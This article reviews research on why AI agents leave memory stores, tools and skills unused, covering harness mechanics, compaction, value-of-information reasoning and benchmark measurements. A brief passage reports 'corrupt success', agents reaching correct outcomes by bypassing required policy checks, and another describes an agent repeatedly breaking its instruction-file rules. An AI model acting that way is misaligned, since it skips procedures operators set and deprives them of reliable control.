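# Why AI agents neglect their memory and tools, and how to measure and correct it

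## How an agent reaches its memory and its tools

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and then choosing the next action. The people who run agents usually also give them tools, such as a web search or a command line, written procedures for recurring jobs, and a store of notes from earlier work. An agent can finish its task without using any of them.

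Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, describes a coding agent that left relevant notes unread although it had the means to read them. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, was asked to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source software project. Before the run, Saha put four notes in a memory store. They covered where the relevant code was and how it behaved, and one was a warning about a particular file. The agent had working tools for reading the store and instructions that recommended them, but it never used the tools in 114 turns. The feature still passed its tests, so the neglect did no visible harm. In two further runs, the surrounding software gave the agent the same notes automatically, and the agent finished in 95 and 102 turns. Three runs are too few to show that the notes saved any work.

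### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs commands and opens files. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of these passes.

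A model's context is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next action. Codex resends the entire history with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Besides the user's message, the first prompt contains a system message, the list of tools, general instructions for the model, a description of which files and networks the agent may access, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The model's output also counts toward this limit.

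A file on disk or a note in a database therefore does not affect the model until text from it, or about it, enters the context.

### How a tool becomes text

The same holds for tools. A developer presents a tool to the model through a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters. The standard example in Anthropic's *Define tools* is a tool named get_weather, with a one-line description about getting the current weather in a place and two parameters, a required location and an optional unit, Celsius or Fahrenheit. When a developer sends a list of definitions, Anthropic's interface writes them into the system prompt. The prompt opens with a sentence telling the model that it has tools, followed by formatting rules, the definitions in a structured notation, and the developer's own instructions. The model does not receive the code of the program behind the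 tool. If the description doesn't say when the tool is useful, the model has to infer this from the name, the rest of the context or habits it acquired in training.

A tool call is text as well. To find the weather in San Francisco, the model writes the name get_weather and fills in the location. The harness intercepts this output before it reaches the user, runs the matching function and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *Memorix*). In Bolin's example, the model's call runs a command that prints a project's README file. The file's contents come back under the same identifier as the call, which shows which call they belong to.

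According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model by default decides on each turn whether to call a tool or reply directly, and it calls one when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context. Some models accept a setting that forces a call, but several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject it with an error, so developers have to influence the choice through wording.

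### Memory stores, and two ways out of them

A model carries nothing over from one session to the next unless something outside it keeps a record. UT Austin's *Repository memory*, a set of slides from a programming course, gives an example. On a Monday, an agent writes a line into a build file that fails on Windows machines. The user explains why, and they spend 40 minutes on the problem, including one wrong repair. On Wednesday, the user asks for a similar addition in a new session, and the agent writes the same faulty line. Nobody had saved the lesson, so the agent was not neglecting its memory when it repeated the mistake.

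A memory store holds notes outside the context that persist between sessions, whether as plain text files, a database or a searchable index. A saved note still has to reach the context at the right time. With automatic delivery, the harness inserts the note without the agent asking. With voluntary lookup, the agent decides to call a tool that searches or reads the store. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) makes the same distinction between "host-scheduled" insertion and "agent-directed" memory calls.

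The main reason for not delivering everything automatically is that notes loaded this way take up context in every future session, according to the UT Austin slides. An archive takes up none until someone searches it, so it can grow without limit, but someone has to think of searching it. In May 2026, the organisers of the AI Village, a project in which models from several companies pursue goals that the organisers set, warned their agents of this problem. Their message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), invited the agents to build extra memory outside the one their harness already maintained, "which you would have to then remember to use!"

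Most products combine the two routes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is typical. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it loads CLAUDE.md, a file of human-written instructions, in full at the start of every session. The agent's own notes are in a separate folder with an index file, MEMORY.md. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first, and leaves the detailed files on disk until the agent opens them.

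Software can also hold back instructions or notes until the agent reaches the files they concern. Claude Code loads an instruction file from a subfolder only once the agent reads something in that subfolder. Saha's software did this with individual notes. It showed the warning about a particular file when the agent first touched that file, about 20 seconds into one run and seven minutes into the other. But automatic delivery can also leave things out. The index that Saha's software inserted at launch had room for only three of the four notes, and the agent had to work out the contents of the missing one from the code.

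### One exchange with a memory tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a worked example of voluntary lookup. A user asks for help answering a customer service ticket. The model replies that it will check its memory for earlier context, and requests the "view" command on a folder called /memories. At this point the model has seen the definition of a tool that can reach its notes, but none of the notes themselves.

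The developer's application receives the request and runs it. The model has no direct access to the storage, and the folder name is a label that the application maps to real files or database entries. The application returns a list of two files and their sizes. One file contains customer service guidelines and the other contains refund policies.

Next the model requests the guidelines, a choice based on the file name. The application returns the text with line numbers. The guidelines include addressing customers by their first name and using empathetic language. The model then offers to draft a reply that follows them and requests the ticket details from the user.

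The agent made two decisions in this exchange, one to look in the folder and one to open the guidelines file. If it had chosen differently at either point, the guidelines would not have entered its context. It did not open the refund policies, which was reasonable because the user had not yet described the ticket. If the ticket turns out to concern a refund, the agent will have to remember that file several steps later, with only its name in the context as a reminder.

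Anthropic says the model checks its memory "automatically" when the tool is present. This is still voluntary lookup as the term is used here, because the interface adds an instruction to look and the model has to issue the call.

### Skills load in two stages

The same difficulty is greater with skills, which are files that each contain a procedure for a class of tasks. An agent may have dozens of skills, and loading them all in full would crowd the context, so harnesses load them in two stages. At the start, the agent sees only each skill's name and description. The full text enters the context if the agent invokes the skill. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, all work this way.

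One of the skills that Lee and colleagues wrote for their experiments is called "Request header reading". Its short description covers handling the headers of web requests and when a server needs them. The matching task asks the agent to make a server read those headers. The agent must judge from the skill's metadata, its name and description, whether the procedure is worth loading, and a capable model may well decide it can do the task unaided. Improving the procedure doesn't affect that judgement, because the agent makes it before reading the procedure.

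### What compaction does to the conversation

Long jobs outgrow the context window. Harnesses usually handle this with compaction, replacing the conversation with something much shorter once it passes a set length. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the replacement was a summary that the model wrote on request. Codex now compacts automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item intended to preserve more of the model's understanding of the earlier conversation.

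A fact that exists only in the conversation survives compaction only if the summary includes it. Saha tested this with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which audited source files through 108 forced compactions. At the start, the agent read ten invented facts, including a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, from a file that was then deleted. The first summary contained none of the ten, and neither did 105 of the later ones. The two exceptions were consecutive and came after one of the agent's own searches accidentally returned the facts to its context. In a parallel run, a memory store also held the ten facts, and the harness reinserted all of them after each of 138 compactions.

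This was one run of each kind. The agent also didn't need the facts until its final report, so a summary that dropped them was not obviously a bad summary. Facts in active use may survive compaction better. All twelve of Saha's graded runs on the Apache Camel feature passed their tests, though each was compacted at least once.

Notes on disk are safer than instructions typed only into the chat, which may be lost in a compaction. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file and adds it back to the context. It reloads an instruction file in a subfolder only when it next reads something in that subfolder.

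Compaction can also leave an agent unaware that it has already made a decision, which gives it little reason to search for the record. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compares ways of compacting a coding agent's conversation partway through a job. With the default summary of the Pi harness, the agent showed no awareness in any run of the first experiment that it had already settled a certain design question. With two other methods, the agent searched for the earlier decision in eleven runs.

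### Four points at which a resource can be lost

First, an agent may be unable to see a note, tool or procedure. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and ignores AGENTS.md, the file name that many other coding agents use. Zhang and colleagues supplied the same rules under each name. On three of their nine tasks, the agent followed the rules in all twelve runs when the file was named CLAUDE.md and in none when it was named AGENTS.md. More diligence would not have helped, because the agent never received the rules.

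The agent may know that a resource exists and not open it, as happened with Saha's four notes.

An agent may open a note and fail to see that it applies. For instance, a warning about trouble on students' Windows machines might not seem relevant to an agent writing an ordinary build rule. The UT Austin slides advise naming the trigger in the note. In this example, the trigger is computing a project's root folder.

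An agent may also have a note in its context, understand it, and still not follow it. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a developer's account of building an app with Claude, describes an instruction file that grew past 500 lines as each failure led to a new rule, but the agent kept breaking the rules. Meiklejohn could not name one mistake that the agent's saved notes had prevented, although in at least one incident the agent had never saved the relevant note.

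A harness's log can show whether a note entered the context and whether the agent asked for it. But when an agent reads a note and then acts against it, the log looks much the same whether the agent missed the note's relevance or recognized it and disregarded the note.

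## How to tell neglect from justified non-use

A log showing that an agent left a note unopened doesn't establish that the agent should have opened it. Saha's coding agent, for instance, may have lost nothing by ignoring its four notes. Calling non-use neglect requires evidence that the agent could see the resource, that it either didn't consult the resource or didn't act on it, and that consulting it was worthwhile given what the agent could know at the time, which takes an experiment to show.

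### When a lookup is worth making

A lookup is worth making when *p* × *G* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that it helps, *G* is the gain if it does, and *C* is the value of the resources it uses.

Suppose searching a memory store uses 800 tokens, and a useful note saves 12,000 tokens of rediscovery. If the agent has a 15% chance of finding such a note, the expected saving is 1,800 tokens and the search is worthwhile. At 5%, the expected saving is only 600 tokens, so it isn't. The break-even chance is 800 ÷ 12,000, or about 6.7%, so searching can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing nine times out of ten. The benefits and drawbacks of searching can also be measured in other units. If a note might warn that a command deletes customer records, even a 1% chance of finding it justifies a search that uses many tokens.

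Decision theorists call this the value of information. *ToolGate* (2026), which concerns agents that work with images, applies the idea to tool calls. Under this rule, an agent should seek outside evidence only when the expected gain in its final performance outweighs the drawbacks of the call.

Looking something up can also do harm. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe 500 people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. Each model answered without web search, with required search, and with optional search. Without search, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling answers to 350 of the questions and good answers to the other 150. Search improved 44% of the poor or middling answers but made 32% of the good ones worse. The expected harm therefore reduces the expected benefit of a search. In the invented example, a search with a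 10% chance of helping is worthwhile because its expected benefit is 1,200 tokens and it uses 800. If there is also a 5% chance that an outdated note misleads the agent into wasting 10,000 tokens, the expected benefit drops to 700 tokens, which is less than the search uses.

It's easy to judge these decisions unfairly in hindsight. Wu and colleagues define the utility of a tool call as the score with the tool minus the score without it, and their optimal policy calls the tool whenever that number is positive. No agent could follow this policy, because it would need to know both scores in advance, and they present it as an upper bound. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search, and 0.85 when it chose for itself, searching on 32% of questions. The hindsight policy scored 0.94 while searching on 39%. GPT-5.5 therefore searched nearly as often as the hindsight policy, but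 its searches didn't raise its average score. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and picking the better of two answers raises the score even if search is useless.

Comparing policies that an agent could actually follow is safer. Mistral 3.1 24B never searched when given the choice and scored 0.70, but it scored 0.83 when required to search. Unless searches are very expensive, that is neglect, and we can tell without knowing which individual questions search would have helped with.

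The chance of a useful result also changes as the work goes on. An agent might reasonably skip its notes when it first reads a task but need them after a second failed build. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats looking things up as a sequence of decisions, each of which uses resources, and reports that agents fail to choose optimally even in simple settings.

*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) offers a practical test of whether an agent had an opportunity to use a helpful skill. Song and Wei ran each task with and without its matching skill and kept only the tasks where the skill raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points, which left 38 combinations of task and model. When the library contained only skills that had passed this test, the agents opened none of them in 12.0% of runs. In a library of 202 skills, that share was 38.5%. These runs are good candidates for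 neglect because a skill that had helped was available. However, four points is a small gain and could be due to chance if there were few test runs.

### From visible to opened to acted on

Three measures describe how an agent uses its tools, skills and memory. The invocation rate is the share of repeated trials in which the agent calls the relevant tool, skill or memory. Tool recall is the share of needed calls that the agent made. Tool precision is the share of the agent's calls that were needed. If a task needs five calls and the agent makes four, three of them needed, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. An agent that calls every available tool has perfect recall but poor precision, so scoring agents on recall alone would reward overuse.

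Recall also depends on someone's list of the calls a task needs. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and skills, Zhang (2026) notes that in a large collection, tools missing from the list may also solve the task. An agent that takes another valid route gets a low recall score without having neglected anything.

Studies also need to define when a skill counts as invoked. Lee and colleagues count an invocation when a tool call returns any part of the skill's main file to the agent or to a helper agent it has started. A call that ends in an error doesn't count. The definition can change the result considerably. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills that people had written specifically for the agents' tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 loaded at least one of these skills in 62% of runs and all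 of them in 49%.

An agent has to see a resource, open it and act on it before the contents can guide its work. If each probability is conditional on the previous step, the three multiply. Suppose that the resource is visible at 90% of opportunities, that the agent opens it half the time when it is visible, and that it acts on the contents in 40% of the cases where it opens them:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

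In another invented example, the resource is visible at 90 out of 100 opportunities, and the agent opens it at 45 and acts on it at 18. Making the resource visible every time would raise the 18% only to 20%, while getting the agent to act on everything it opens would raise it to 45%. A developer who saw only the 18% wouldn't know this and might try to make the resource more visible.

Simple code can check a log to see whether and when the agent opened a resource. *Evidence Over Anecdotes* (Martinelli Benedetti, 2026) describes such a check at PagerDuty, a software company that keeps its engineering standards in skills. The check looks for a call to a standards skill before the agent's first edit to a file. The order matters because guidance the agent reads after writing the code can only lead to rework.

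It is harder to establish whether an agent acted on what it read. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) has a model answer each question with and without retrieved memories. A second model then labels the memory beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. "Ignored" means that the answer didn't change, but this is weak evidence that the model disregarded the memory. The model may have read the memory and found that it supported the answer it would have given anyway.

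The multiplied chain also omits the effect that a skill's name and description can have on the agent's work even if the agent never opens the skill. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compared the same tasks with and without skills and found 553 that went from fail to pass and 324 that went from pass to fail. In some of the 324, the agent opened no skill. The 18% is therefore only the share of opportunities at which the agent acts on the resource's contents.

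### Why passing the task proves little

The final result is often the same whether or not the agent uses the resource. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) checked 3,920 requirements of software tasks with and without a relevant skill, and 2,711 of the checks (69.2%) gave the same result either way. For those requirements, an evaluator cannot tell from the outcome whether the agent opened the skill, followed it or ignored it.

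An agent can also succeed while skipping a step that the operator cares about, so a correct refund doesn't show that the agent read the refund policy. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by violating procedure, such as bypassing a required policy check. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), which summarises that work, 27% to 78% of the reported successes on a customer-service benchmark contained such violations.

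A failed task doesn't show that an agent neglected a resource, because the agent may have consulted the resource and misapplied it. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored a skill's guidance in 10.0% of the cases it examined where agents had skills. In many of these, the guidance was plausible, but the agent applied it mechanically or missed a condition.

Comparing the runs in which an agent looked something up with the runs in which it didn't can mislead, because the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models coding and mathematics problems, once with a tool for searching a small library of skills and once without it. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B was 14.2 percentage points more accurate where it retrieved a skill than where it didn't. But it had been searching on problems it found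 easier, and on those problems it did 39.4 points worse than it had done without the search tool. On one coding benchmark, the error was reversed. Three models seemed to do worse when they retrieved skills, but they did better on those problems than they had done without the tool.

Comparing runs on the same problems reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In Zhang's counterexample, an agent succeeds at random in half its runs and happens to use a useless tool only in the runs that are going to succeed. Every run with a tool call then succeeds, while separate runs of the same problems without the tool succeed half the time, so the tool appears to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points. If agents instead use a tool when they are already in trouble, the tool appears to cause the trouble.

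Something like this could explain part of what Cho and Park found, and they say that their measure isn't an unbiased causal effect. When they replaced the skills with uninformative filler text, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, did 10.2 points worse on the coding problems where it searched, compared with 15.9 points worse with the real skills. Most of the apparent harm therefore didn't depend on what the skills contained. Either any interruption makes this model perform worse, or it tends to search in runs that are going badly.

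### Why one run proves little

The same agent can behave very differently on the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) ran several models three times each on an expense-reimbursement task, and a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Variation between runs also affects the average score on a whole benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of real software problems, and the overall pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run of each problem they counted.

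Occasional neglect is especially easy to miss. Martinelli Benedetti compared one large standards skill with a set of smaller ones divided by subject, and in both versions a reminder to consult the standards accompanied every user message. The agent loaded the right standards in all 45 trials with the single skill and in 42 of 45 with the divided set. In the other three, it invoked no skill. At that rate, a developer who tried the divided version three times would have had about an 81% chance of seeing no problem. There were too few trials to show that dividing the skill caused the misses. If both versions were equally reliable, all three misses would fall on the divided one about 12% of the time.

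The planned *Skill Roulette* study would repeat trials on a much larger scale. Lee and colleagues intend to run 20,400 trials with four harnesses and two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They will count how often the agent invokes the relevant skill as they vary factors such as the wording of the skill's description, the number of other skills on offer and the phrasing of the task. They estimate the cost at just under $2,000, or between 5 and 16 cents a trial, so most developers could afford to run repeated trials. As of early December 2026, they had published the plan but no results.

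Before the main experiment, each of the four pairings of task and skill must pass an entry check, in which Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 has to invoke the skill in all 60 trials. A perfect score puts the 95% lower confidence bound on the invocation rate just above 95%, because an agent with a true rate of 95% would invoke the skill in all 60 trials only about 4.6% of the time. The check makes it less likely that a later drop in invocations comes from a poorly matched skill. It covers only one of the eight combinations of harness and model, so the tasks may suit that combination better than the others.

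The plan also includes a calculation showing why moderate unreliability matters in longer jobs. If a job requires four skills and the agent invokes each independently with probability 0.6, it invokes all four with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At 0.5 each, the figure is about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real decisions are unlikely to be fully independent and an agent may notice a missing step and recover.

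Most experimental conditions will have ten trials for each task and combination. With ten trials on each side of a comparison, only a difference of at least 40 percentage points is statistically significant. A change that made an agent skip a skill 25 percentage points more often would usually go undetected in any one comparison, so a null result would be weak evidence that the change had no effect.

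The study also can't establish neglect in the full sense. Lee and colleagues test only whether the agent opens the skills, so the skills contain generic instructions and no real procedure, and an agent that skips one loses nothing. The agent can't know that beforehand, so a miss is still some evidence of how it judges skills by their names and descriptions. But showing that skipping a skill made the results worse would require skills that help.

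### Four conditions to compare

The most informative experiment runs each task several times under each of four conditions: the resource is absent, available but optional, required by an explicit instruction, or placed directly in the prompt so that the agent has nothing to open. Comparing each pair of conditions isolates a different factor.

| Conditions compared | What a difference between them isolates |
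|---|---|
| Absent and placed in the prompt | Whether the content helps this agent once it has it |
| Absent and required | Whether the resource is worth having after the cost of fetching it |
| Absent and available | The net effect of offering the resource, including any effect of its description |
| Available and required | The agent's failure to open a resource it could see |
| Required and placed in the prompt | Failures in fetching, such as a poor search query, a partial read or a late one |
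| Available and placed in the prompt | The combined loss from not opening the resource and from fetching it badly |

If the agent does no better with the content in its prompt than without it, the content may be useless for the task, in which case ignoring it was justified, or the content may be good and the agent fails to act on it. To tell which, someone has to check the content separately, for instance by confirming that a person who follows it gets the task right.

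Two experiments come close to this design. Liu and colleagues ran 84 tasks three times in each of several conditions, including the first three in this design. Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested whether coding agents would consult documentation for features too new to be in their training data (*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*).

| Pass rate | Absent | Available | Required | In the prompt |
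|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Liu and colleagues) | 35.4% | 51.2% | 55.4% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 (Liu and colleagues) | 21.8% | 38.9% | 38.5% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Liu and colleagues) | 20.5% | 31.6% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Next.js documentation (Vercel) | 53% | 53% | 79% | 100% (index only) |

Liu and colleagues tested three models, which differed in how much they lost when they could choose whether to load skills. Qwen scored 20.7 points higher when required to load the skills than when it had none, but it gained only about half as much when it could choose, which is substantial neglect. Claude scored about four points lower when it could choose than when it was required to load them, but with 252 runs in each condition, that gap could well be chance. Kimi already loaded skills in 86% of runs, and forcing it to load them all made no difference to its score. If the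 skills could have helped Kimi further, the obstacle was in how it used them.

Vercel's results look like a clear case of neglect. The agent never invoked the documentation skill in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was no better with the skill available than with no documentation. Telling the agent to use the skill raised invocation above 95% and the pass rate to 79%. But the agent did open the skill in the other 44% of cases without being told to, so if opening it helps, the pass rate should have risen somewhat. Perhaps the agent opened it mainly on tasks it would have passed anyway. The test suite also seems to have been small, since every pass rate Vercel reports matches a whole number of tasks out of 19.

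The instruction itself may also have helped. It told the agent to explore the project before invoking the skill, and Vercel found that a blunter order to invoke the skill led the agent to miss necessary changes elsewhere in the project. A condition that requires use can therefore change more than whether the agent opens the resource. Its wording should be as neutral as possible, and a control group could receive the same advice about exploring with no skill to invoke. Vercel's prompt condition was also mixed. It gave the agent an index of the documentation and an instruction to prefer reading the files over relying on memory from training, so the agent still had to open the files.

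Zhang suggests a further condition in which the agent can see the skills' names and descriptions but can't open them. This lets an experimenter tell whether an available skill changed the result through its contents or merely through its presence in the prompt. Extra computation can also confuse the comparison, since an agent that must look something up may take more steps. Zhang cites an experiment by Hajimiri and colleagues in which a plain web agent, allowed 15 steps instead of 10 and given shortened page descriptions, matched or beat three agents with added memory or skills.

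These comparisons all use averages over many tasks. To show that an agent was wrong to skip a resource at one moment, an experimenter would have to save the complete state of the work just before the decision and continue from it many times, with the agent opening the resource in only half of the continuations. Inserting the missing lookup into the old log isn't enough, because everything after it might have gone differently. In another experiment Zhang cites, Gonuguntla found that switching to a different model partway through a coding task changed between 61% and 94% of the actions that followed.

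## How often agents leave a memory store unopened

How often an agent looks in its memory store varies greatly with the task. Saha's coding agent had one run in which the store held relevant notes that were not delivered automatically, and it never looked at them. In *Recall or Recheck?* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, two strong models searched their memory on 98–99% of the tasks that needed it. The studies differ in whether the request hinted at the past and whether the agent could find the same information elsewhere, so averaging their results would mean little.

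### Reading the tickets again

*MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 47 simulated workplace timelines. Each is a history of a software team's chat messages, work tickets and code, averaging 40 events. The agent can reach this information only through tools, and some of it conflicts. It receives about three questions per timeline, one at a time, without knowing how many are coming. In one example, it has to work out the date on which a colleague first reported a bug from messages that give dates only as "today" or "last month". Information found for one question may help with the next, so a place to save notes could be useful.

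Deshpande and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without memory tools, with Mem0, and with Zep. Mem0 and Zep are ready-made memory systems that an agent can save to and search. They averaged the results over five runs.

| Average correctness | No memory tools | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.601 | 0.610 | 0.601 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.144 | 0.118 | 0.140 |

The standard deviations were between 0.03 and 0.06, larger than any difference the memory tools made. Both models are more than a year old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

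Deshpande and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use the memory tools effectively and generally fetched information again instead. They base this on the repeated fetching and don't report how often either model called the memory tools. In one run, GPT-5 opened the same ticket on its 8th tool call and again on its 25th. A model acting as judge classed 20.6% of GPT-5's tool calls as redundant when it had no memory tools, and 21.4% when it had either Mem0 or Zep. Deshpande and colleagues call this a clear increase, but 0.8 percentage points is very small.

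It's also unclear whether the agents had much to gain from the memory tools. The timelines averaged about 4,000 tokens and the longest had about 11,000, so they fit easily in either model's context window, although the agents also had to read code. Once an agent has read a ticket, the text is already in its context, and saving a copy adds little. The scores would look the same whether the agents neglected a useful memory or correctly ignored one they didn't need.

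### One run with notes in the store

Saha's experiment comes closer to testing neglect, because the store already held notes about the task. In one of twelve graded runs on the same programming task, the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns.

| Runs | Memory store | Automatic delivery | The agent's own use of the memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None | Not possible |
| 2 | Empty at the start | None | At most one note saved per run |
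| 3 | Empty at the start | Switched on, with nothing to deliver | At most one note saved per run |
| 1 | Four relevant notes | None | None |
| 3 | Four relevant notes | Switched on | Some in every run |

In the last three runs, the agent began using the memory tools after the harness delivered notes. In one run, the harness showed it a short index of three notes, and the agent used its first three tool calls to open them in full. In another, it searched the store about 17 seconds after starting. In the third, it looked up a note, deleted a warning that its own work had made obsolete, and saved a new note recording that the feature was finished. Saha concludes that agents use memory voluntarily "after and because of delivery, not instead of it".

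The voluntary run shows that a capable model can leave relevant notes unread, but a single run isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. Even if agents consulted the store in 95% of such runs, they would leave it unread in one run out of twenty. The 114 turns aren't independent trials either, because an agent that has settled into searching the code is likely to keep doing it.

The comparison with the other runs is also weak evidence. Four runs had notes in the store, and the agent used the memory tools in three of them. Even if delivery made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the one run where the agent didn't use them was the run without delivery.

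Even if larger samples confirmed the pattern, they wouldn't show that the agent had judged the same choice differently, because after delivery it knew that the store held something about its task. Without delivery, it knew only that a store existed, and that store might have been empty, as it was at the start of five other runs. Delivery therefore gave the agent a reason to raise its estimate of *p*, the chance that a lookup would help, in the rule *p* × *G* > *C*.

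### When the agent has to decide for itself

A much larger experiment compares automatic searches with searches that the agent must start. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, created 20 fictional users, each of whom has 25 sessions with a personal assistant. In some sessions the assistant operates an application, in others it produces a document or other saved item, and in the rest it answers questions about the user's past.

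In one session, the user asks the assistant to switch an order from her personal card to the payment method that matches her work. Her account has three work cards, and the right one depends on what she said months earlier about protecting the identities of the moderators she works with. She doesn't repeat this, so the assistant has to retrieve it from memory.

Of the 500 sessions, 489 depend on something from an earlier session. An agent could therefore use its memory in nearly every session, provided the store has kept the necessary information.

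In the scheduled setting, the harness searches the store at fixed points, with the user's message as the query, and adds the results to the context. In the autonomous setting, the agent decides whether to search and what to search for. The agent ran on Qwen3.7-Plus. With add-on memory systems such as Mem0, Zep and MemOS, it searched at least once in an average of 57.3% of autonomous sessions and left the store unopened in the other 43% or so.

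Success rates also fell. A session that used an application counted as a success if the agent scored at least 0.75 on each kind of memory the task required, whether personal facts or procedures.

| Success in sessions using an application | Scheduled | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Exact memories supplied | 83.90% | 82.93% |
| Recent history placed in the context | 21.46% | 16.67% |
| Hermes | 26.34% | 10.42% |
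| MemOS | 19.12% | 8.33% |
| Zep | 18.41% | 2.08% |
| Mem0 | 12.42% | 10.42% |

Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory, shows one of the largest falls, but it is a poor test of scheduling. It seems to have kept its built-in memory tools in both settings, so it probably decided for itself when to use them in both. But Qin and colleagues made the user's requests vaguer in the autonomous setting, which may have led Hermes to search less often, or to find less when it did search. The 57.3% figure doesn't cover Hermes.

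MemOS and Zep allow a cleaner comparison because the harness ran their searches in the scheduled setting, though vaguer requests could still explain part of their fall in success. The first two rows of the table help separate the effects, because in those conditions the agent had nothing to look up. When it received exactly the memories it needed, the vaguer requests made almost no difference. When it had up to 128,000 tokens of context containing recent history, its success fell by about five percentage points, which could be chance. Success fell by 11 points with MemOS and 16 with Zep, so unopened stores or badly chosen queries probably caused some of the decline.

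The evidence is less clear for the other kinds of session. On questions about the user's past, the score of the agent with recent history in its context fell from 30.71% to 14.29%, although it had no lookup that it could forget to make. In sessions that produced a document or other saved item, two of the add-on systems, A-Mem and ReMe, did better in the autonomous setting.

The two settings also seem to cover different numbers of sessions. Hermes's scheduled score matches 54 successes in 205 sessions, and its autonomous score matches 5 in 48. Zep's 2.08% would be one success in 48. If the two sets of sessions were equally difficult, the drops for Hermes, MemOS and Zep would be larger than chance normally produces. But each method ran only once, and the smaller set may have been harder.

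Even when the harness searched the store every time, in the scheduled setting, the add-on systems succeeded in fewer than a fifth of the sessions that used an application. Mem0's success rate fell by only two percentage points when the agent had to decide for itself whether to search, which suggests that its searches were contributing little. A developer who saw only the 57.3% figure might greatly overestimate how much forcing a search would help with these systems.

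### Agents that look almost every time

The phone agents in *Recall or Recheck?* could search their memory, check the apps on the phone, or do both. Nobody told them which tasks needed which source, so they had to judge from the request. On tasks that required older information, alone or together with the phone's current state, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini-3.7-Flash consulted both sources 98–99% of the time. They failed on tasks about the past mainly because their searches returned incomplete information.

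The same two models also adjusted to the task, skipping memory in 21–41% of the cases where the apps contained everything they needed. They still searched it in the rest, so their near-perfect record on the historical tasks came with many unnecessary searches.

A smaller model, UI-Venus-2-9B, used only the apps in 22% of the tasks about the past and 27% of those that needed both sources. It failed every time it did so. This is stronger evidence of neglect than a low search rate alone, because the agent skipped the store on tasks where the apps couldn't replace it.

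The models alone can't explain the gap between these results and the 57.3% in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, because users in that benchmark deliberately leave out what they have said before. A request to fix a payment may therefore not look like a question about the past.

Agents can also keep consulting their memory throughout a long task. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules and goal the player must discover by acting. The researchers gave each of 25 games its own GPT-5.5 agent, with a memory store and tools for saving, searching and editing its contents.

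Furgale and colleagues report 27,115 deliberate reads, but they are counting search results. Each search returned 9.7 results on average, so the agents made roughly 2,800 searches, or more than 100 per game. In the games they won, the agents looked in memory a median of 1.63 times per decision (a turn that ends with the agent submitting moves), and in the other games 1.21 times.

Across the 25 games, lookups per decision had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the number of levels completed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. With 25 games, a correlation that strong is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation between notes saved per decision and levels completed was 0.36, which could be due to chance.

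Neither correlation shows that using memory caused the agents to win. An agent that has begun to understand a game has more worth saving and finding later, while one that is still confused may have nothing useful in its store. The operators also stopped 16 of the runs early. Furgale and colleagues describe the results as associations.

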